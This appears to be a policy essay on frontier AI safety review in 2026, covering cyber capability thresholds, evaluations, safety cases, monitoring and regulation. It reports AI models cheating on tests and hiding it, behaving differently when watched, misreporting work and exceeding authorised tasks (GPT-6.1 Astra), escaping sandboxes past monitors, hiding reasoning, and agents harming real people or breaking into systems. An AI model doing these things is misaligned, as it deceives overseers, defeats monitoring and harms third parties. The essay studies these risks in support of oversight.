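Anthropic's argument is serious, but it is only an argument against pausing alone. It is no reason to think that the thresholds were in the wrong place, and it would not apply to a stop that bound every developer. Some competitor will nearly always be carrying on, so a company that accepts the argument can hardly make a credible promise to stop by itself. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such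 promises from any laboratory worthless. That last conclusion seems too strong, since OpenAI did hold back training for weeks in the summer of 2026, though it did so after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Why the line comes too late to stop the first crossing

A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a law forbids training a model that can break into well-defended networks unaided. When Corrin, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, starts its training run on 1 March, it doesn't know whether the model will be able to do this. If tests in July show that it can, Corrin has already broken the law. The government can still forbid Corrin to use, release or improve the model, and can forbid competitors to copy the method, but somebody could steal the model.

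OpenAI faced a similar situation with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Staff were already working with the model. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and tightened the rules for the rest.

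Testing at intervals during the run would give an earlier warning than waiting until the end. If Corrin tests once a month, a dangerous ability can go unnoticed for at most about a month, provided the tests detect it. But a half-trained model can look harmless because it hasn't yet had the post-training that makes its knowledge usable.

Forecasts could in theory give a warning before the training run begins. Developers can extrapolate from a series of smaller models, but this works poorly for particular skills, such as GPT-3's arithmetic. They can also extrapolate from earlier frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, does this for hacking by estimating the length of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports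 that AISI's estimate of this length's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to nearly six. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the new trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that the tests had become too easy for these two models, which made any further forecast very uncertain.

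AISI's practical predictions were no more accurate. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for them to attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the new range, but GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, AISI concluded that capabilities exceeded its forecasts in 2026 even though it kept raising them.

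All of these errors were in the same direction, which is a strong argument for a safety margin. A developer can set the line at an easier task than the one it fears, or act when it can't rule out the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did in August. But at a doubling time of 4.7 months, a twofold margin lasts less than five months, about as long as Corrin's training run. Stopping GPT-6 Astra before training would have required a margin wide enough to put the limit at success on something like The Last Ones, and that limit would also have stopped models that never came near Zero Energy.

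The choice of test affects how much warning there is. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before GPT-6 Astra, failed Zero Energy every time, so its success rate there could not be used to predict how its successor would do. Tests with tasks of varying difficulty were more informative. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that GPT-5.6 Sol already solved 17% of the hard challenges in the company's FrontierCyber test, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39%.

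### The Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its best evidence came from experiments in which security experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. They gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to take control of a hardened operating system.

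This is impressive, but the definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only a browser and an operating system. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI evidently had to judge whether the model met the definition, and it chose the more cautious reading.

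The rating applied both to people misusing the model and to the model acting harmfully on its own. For its own staff's use, OpenAI introduced weight encryption, stricter isolation, and monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions that could alert staff to stop a task. New versions had to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then went through a period of restricted use. For the public release, OpenAI trained the model to resist attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work. In testing, it refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

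The rating contributed to short delays in development and release, but it did not cause the two-week training pause that summer, which followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after confirming the rating. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

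AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about three months after the release. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the corporate network, its management and the research division. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate way in. The model started on a machine with a network connection but no login details, and had to obtain a research division administrator's scrambled password, which an attacker can use to log in. AISI gave it the goal but no hints.

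| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

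Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limitations of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

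Testing without safeguards was right, because a capability threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards can fail. The router mistake and the missing password protection are more serious problems, because OpenAI's definition requires a hardened target. Even so, an attack that a model planned from a goal alone and carried out unaided by a new route is very close to the end-to-end attacks in that definition. AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both models.

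The table also shows a drawback of capability thresholds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same rating because both are above the threshold, but GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 60% less per successful attack and works nearly three times as fast, so a criminal with the same budget could attempt many more attacks with it.

### How tests mislead

Passing a well-designed test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw the ability out. Better instructions, software tools, further training or more time can raise a score, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound for this reason. The amount of computation matters a lot. AISI's February estimate of hacking ability allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, but the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million.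 With the smaller allowance it would presumably have failed, and AISI might have concluded that the network was safe. AISI thinks a larger token allowance or a human guide could improve even on the results it got.

Safety training can also hide an ability, because a model that refuses to answer gets no marks. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions, below the passing mark of 80% that OpenAI had set. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Testers can avoid some of the uncertainty that refusals cause by using a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI did for its Critical tests in biology.

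A test becomes saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed an old threshold, but not how close the model is to the next one. OpenAI retired both tests it had used for the High rating in cybersecurity because they were saturated, and suspects that two of its four biology tests are becoming saturated too. Replacing saturated tests keeps evaluations useful but makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. If a regulator's threshold named a particular test, the regulator would also have to amend the rule to replace that test.

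Scores can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two zero-days, so the improvement was real in this case.

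In other cases a model gets a high score by cheating. OpenAI found that early versions of its models could work out the number of correct answers on one protein test from a label left in the software. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had attempted it, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

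## What an adequate safety review has to examine

Test results rarely settle whether a developer should go ahead, so someone still has to decide, usually in a hurry and with a lot of the company's money at stake. A review trigger exists to produce that decision, so a careless review makes the rule nearly worthless.

### Conditions for a serious review

A safety review has to happen early enough to prevent harm, give reviewers enough access, apply a standard written beforehand, use reviewers who gain nothing from approval, and be able to end in refusal. Without all of these, it is a formality, even if the developer submits every document on time.

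The timing of a safety review matters because some harms are irreversible. A company can't get stolen model weights back, so a review that starts after the theft can only help explain how it happened.

Reviewers need access to unpublished material because companies leave things out of what they publish. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI had sped up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below two, that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research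 group says*. 1.97 is less than 2, but only someone who had read both versions could see how small the difference was. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier Anthropic report, the reviewers had access to five passages left out of the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Without a written standard, a reviewer and a company can agree on every fact and still be unable to tell whether the model passed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, an objection it could raise only because Anthropic had set one.

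A company's own safety staff know its models best, but their employer loses money when they say no. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies. In Mint's 2024 report *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, he warned that "if there are no hard constraints, then it is easy to do motivated reasoning" about cutting tests short to keep up with competitors.

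Finally, if approval is certain, the developer has no reason to fix anything before applying, and the reviewers are just giving advice. Reviewers needn't refuse applications often, but developers have to believe that theirs could be refused.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case gives the reviewer specific claims and evidence to challenge. Its main claim should name the model, the setting and the period. "Our engineers can use this model to write code on our internal network until December without it causing serious damage" is much better than "Our model is safe," which is too vague to review. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together should be enough to establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, training records or the design of a security system.

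The developer has to convince the reviewer that the model is safe, and if the evidence is incomplete, the reviewer doesn't approve it. Many safety checks instead let the model go ahead unless a reviewer finds something wrong. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, which has the model, the data and most of the money. It also prevents a model from being approved by default because the reviewer ran out of time.

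The main drawback is that nobody may be able to meet the burden. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. If that is right, a regulator that insists on a convincing case would have to refuse every sufficiently capable model, which would amount to a ban. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, would rather have outside investigators test their own hypotheses and publish the evidence, as scientists do. These problems are a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to stop asking for one, because writing the argument down is a good way to find out which parts nobody can support.

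A reviewer tests a safety case by checking whether its evidence is true and looking for ways the claim could still be false if it is. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did some of this testing at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security limits. The first flaw would have invalidated a safety case that assumed the monitor saw everything. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws in its live safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

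### A safety case for internal use

Suppose that the hypothetical company Corrin finishes training its model in July and wants its engineers to use it as a coding agent for the rest of the year. It claims that the model will not covertly do serious damage inside the company in that time. For the argument, Corrin could borrow the four claims that Apollo is assessing at OpenAI, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. They concern subversion, meaning that a model secretly works against its developers:

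- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

To support its claim about training, Corrin searched its records for tasks that rewarded the model for deceiving people, and removed the few it found. The reviewer asks how much of the record Corrin searched and whether the deception would have been obvious to the people or software doing the searching. For the claim about internal use, Corrin has only a two-week trial with a few engineers. Corrin's monitor flagged nothing during the trial, which is weak evidence if the monitor might miss problems.

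The test results look stronger, but they can't show that the model never attempts sabotage. Corrin put the model in 1,000 staged situations where it had the opportunity and an apparent motive to sabotage something, and it never did. If the true rate of sabotage is p per task, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tasks is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So Corrin can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the engineers give the model 100,000 tasks a month, that still allows up to 300 attempts a month, though the real number may well be zero.

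The calculation treats the staged situations as a fair sample of real work, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in one. If it does, another million trials would only give Corrin a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it is being watched. AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), and they disagreed about whether such staged temptations are meaningful evidence at all. Corrin's case therefore depends heavily on its monitor.

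### Whether monitoring can fill the gap

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is usually another AI model, which reads the agent's actions and often the reasoning the agent writes as it works.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that monitorability is getting worse. The underlying research, presented in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), tested frontier models before release, and some of the decline was faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a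 strong competition student about 40 minutes. The most any earlier model had managed was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If 45% of Corrin's possible 300 attempts a month also succeeded without raising an alarm, 135 would go undetected. To show by testing alone that the number is below one a month, Corrin would need about 135,000 realistic trials without a single attempt.

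That estimate is pessimistic. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards and ordered it to escape. The model still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning should do better, at least while the agent does its important thinking in writing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, and in May it judged that existing methods largely worked for the models of the time. But the results mean that Corrin can't reuse last year's safety case for this year's model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

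Corrin has found no sign of danger, but it can't show that the model is safe. It would pass a review that required the reviewer to prove danger, but if Corrin had to prove safety, it would fail unless it made a smaller claim. To support a smaller claim, it could cut the model off from the internet, keep it away from the monitoring software and have an engineer approve every change to important code. The engineers would get less work out of the model, but the safety argument would depend less on what the model is inclined to do and more on what it can reach, which is easier to check.

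### Reviews at different stages

The same model can go through review at several stages, and the reviewer knows more at each one but can prevent less.

| Review before | What the reviewer can examine | Harms it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Plans, forecasts, security, earlier models | None from this model, though the reviewer may not foresee them |
| Internal deployment | The trained model, its training records and first test results | Escapes and attacks on outsiders during training or testing; early theft of the weights |
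| Public release | All of this, plus the record of internal use | The same, plus sabotage inside the company and the model's help in building its successor |

Testing can cause real harm, even when reviewers run it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

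Review before release is especially weak against harms from internal use. AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some of these models may never reach the market, Inc. Russia reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People tend to be bad at estimating this, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A reviewer who waited for a public release would have missed it.

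Reviewing before internal deployment catches more, but a model that keeps changing may have no clear deployment date. A regulator could instead review at regular intervals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators chose a four-week window and assessed the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had at the time, whether or not a release was coming. A dangerous model could still appear between reviews, so periodic review probably works best alongside a rule that any large jump in capability triggers an extra review.

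### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or telling users what work it had done. The model had improved in other ways, and according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks.

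So a company's own review can end in refusal, even for a flagship product shortly before the company's developer conference. This is decent evidence that internal reviews are not always for show, but weaker evidence that they are enough. OpenAI set the standard, its own employees judged whether the model met it, and its managers could have overruled them. The company was also under unusual public pressure after the summer's break-ins, which made refusal easier than it would have been a year earlier.

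The refusal also came too late to prevent any harm from training or testing. The tests had caught the model misreporting its actions, but a model that hid the same tendency better might have passed.

### Outside reviewers inside the companies

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models. These groups mostly got a model to test and learned much less about how the company had trained it or was using it. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, has continuing, employee-like access to the company.

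Anthropic began such an arrangement with METR in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work with its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can publish their conclusions.

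Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out how they will work, and thezvi quotes many of the terms.

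| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
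| Transluce | Spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which was one of the principles it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is much harder to defend if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime.

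Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say these agreements fall well short of it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If employees who are not on a pre-approved list contact Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A bigger gap, thezvi notes, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

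At both companies, outsiders have the right to look and to publish, but the company still decides whether to train, use or release the model. Publicity is therefore the reviewers' main source of power, and redactions can greatly weaken it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the embedded team, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so, which it did not have after the summer pilot at OpenAI. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).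 This tradeoff would be much less severe if the reviewer had the power to refuse, because the review could then have an effect without the public seeing all the evidence.

### Too few reviewers, and who pays them

Security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of practice. METR assessed Anthropic's research speed with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

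Some reviewers have had far less time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. They had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators later wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". More capable agents will help, but reviewers will then depend on the kind of system they are supposed to review.

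Small teams can still be useful. Two researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and staff who stay inside a company don't have to start from scratch with each review. But finding one flaw is much easier than showing that there are no others, so a shortage of reviewers matters more when they must confirm that a model is safe than when they must look for flaws. The shortage mostly causes delays if the developer has to prove that a model is safe, but it lets dangerous models through if reviewers have to prove that a model is dangerous.

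Another common worry is that reviewers depend financially on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from those companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators rule out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. Others have closer ties, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even a reviewer that refuses payment is under pressure if it needs the company's goodwill to be given access again, and companies currently choose their reviewers. A regulator could solve most of these problems by charging every developer a fee and assigning the reviewers itself.

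It would not establish how much risk the reviewers should accept. AISI's leaders wrote in their November letter that developers currently set this limit themselves and that outsiders often can't check whether they keep to it. AISI planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management within weeks. In the meantime, a reviewer can hold a company to its own stated limit, or reject a case like Corrin's because the evidence doesn't support the claim. But if Corrin could show convincingly that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, one competent reviewer might approve the model and another might refuse it without either being mistaken about the evidence.

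## Who can refuse permission under current laws and bills

If two competent reviewers can look at the same evidence and disagree about Corrin's model, the law has to specify who decides. Most of the rules governments have adopted don't give anyone the power to refuse permission. Several US bills would, but they give it to different decision-makers, including a cabinet secretary, an intelligence agency and a judge.

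The law also has to settle whether a developer can go ahead if it gets no answer. Disclosure laws and emergency powers let it proceed unless somebody stops it (default approval), while a licensing requirement normally makes it wait until somebody agrees (default refusal).

### Rules that governments have adopted

| Rule | Trigger and stage | Reviewer | Who may refuse | Ground for refusal | If the reviewer does nothing |
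|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Large training run; the Commission can act once the model is on the market | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious systemic risk | Model stays on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a frontier model, plus regular reports on internal use | The developer | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead |
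| New York's RAISE Act | Release of a frontier model | The developer | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | A company volunteers a model before sharing it with other partners | Federal agencies | Nobody | None | Release goes ahead |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | A company signs | Internal and external auditors | Nobody | None | Company carries on |

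Developers don't need permission to release a model in the EU, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce their duties under the AI Act. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether it is complying. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

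The European Commission has a real power to refuse, but it comes late. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", so the burden of proof is mostly on the Commission. Withdrawing a model from the European market also doesn't stop the developer from using it elsewhere to build the next one.

The disclosure duties in California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own published safety framework, but can't order it to hold back a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

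The vetoed SB 1047 was much stricter. The *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a California Assembly document, says the bill would have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would not have needed an official's approval to release a model. They would have judged for themselves whether the risk was unreasonable, and the state could have sued them if they judged wrongly.

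At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes it as a voluntary vetting regime. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order gives agencies no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming during the access period.

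The accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Its signatories include Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP reports that it relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits and leaves room for later regulation. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Senator Adam Schiff replied that the profit motive is too strong, and raised the same worry about competitors that Anthropic cited when it dropped its commitment to pause.

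The administration has since put some pressure on developers to have the audits done. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and that this group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline would break a promise to the president, but it would not break the law under the accord. A company that meets the deadline can still release a model its auditors object to.

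### How the government stopped Anthropic's models in June 2026

The executive order disclaimed any power to license models, but in the same month the administration used export restrictions to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that it applied both inside and outside the United States.

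Export law restricts who may have a technology but doesn't address whether anyone should use it, as a safety review would. The Commerce Department decides which technologies a company needs a licence to send abroad, and revealing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. These rules are hard to apply to an online service, which usually doesn't know its customers' citizenship and may have to cut off nearly everyone to be sure of complying. Read literally, a ban on access by any foreign national would also cover the company's own foreign engineers.

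Export law is attractive to a government that wants to act quickly because it requires little procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirement to consult the public and from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. A company can still apply for a licence or argue that the government has violated the Constitution, but it has no right to a prompt hearing at which officials must show that its model is dangerous.

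On 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Schiff, wrote to the administration to ask what its policy was on restricting models. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and described the process as a black box. They noted that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. By then, the White House had reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing, but it had not disclosed the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

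The senators worried mainly that if American models could become unavailable overnight, customers might switch to Chinese ones, which they can download and keep. They wanted Congress to write the procedure into law. Their letter doesn't show that the two models were safe, and the government may have had good reasons to act. But without a published standard, outsiders couldn't judge those reasons, and Anthropic's competitors couldn't learn from the case what they needed to fix.

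It also casts doubt on whether the "voluntary" tests in the June order are voluntary in practice, because a company is likely to agree to a test if it thinks the alternative is a sudden restriction. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

### The bills and drafts in Congress

The leading proposals are forms of review, except for the Sanders–Casar bill, which is mainly a prohibition. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers.

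| Proposal | Trigger and stage | Reviewer | Who may refuse | Ground for refusal | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Continuous review of the largest developers; emergency orders at any stage | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Work continues |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Private verifiers | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Model lacks approval | Release waits |
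| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger | The secretary has to act to block release |
| American AI Security Act | Before release, and after a substantial modification | National Security Agency (NSA) | NSA, through its recommendations | Company has not carried out the recommendations | Release goes ahead after the deadline |
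| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Before release | Energy Department | Nobody, on the test results | Company has not taken part in testing | Release goes ahead |
| National AI Charter Act (framework only) | Before release of a high-risk system | Government testing facilities | Federal government | Developer has not shown the system is safe | Release waits |
| Anthropic's draft | When the Commerce Department goes to court | Private evaluators, who certify themselves | Federal court | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Model stays available |

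The Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar a company from releasing its model if it refused to take part in the Energy Department's tests. Releasing the model anyway would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. A company that took part could release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The results would mainly help Congress decide on a permanent system.

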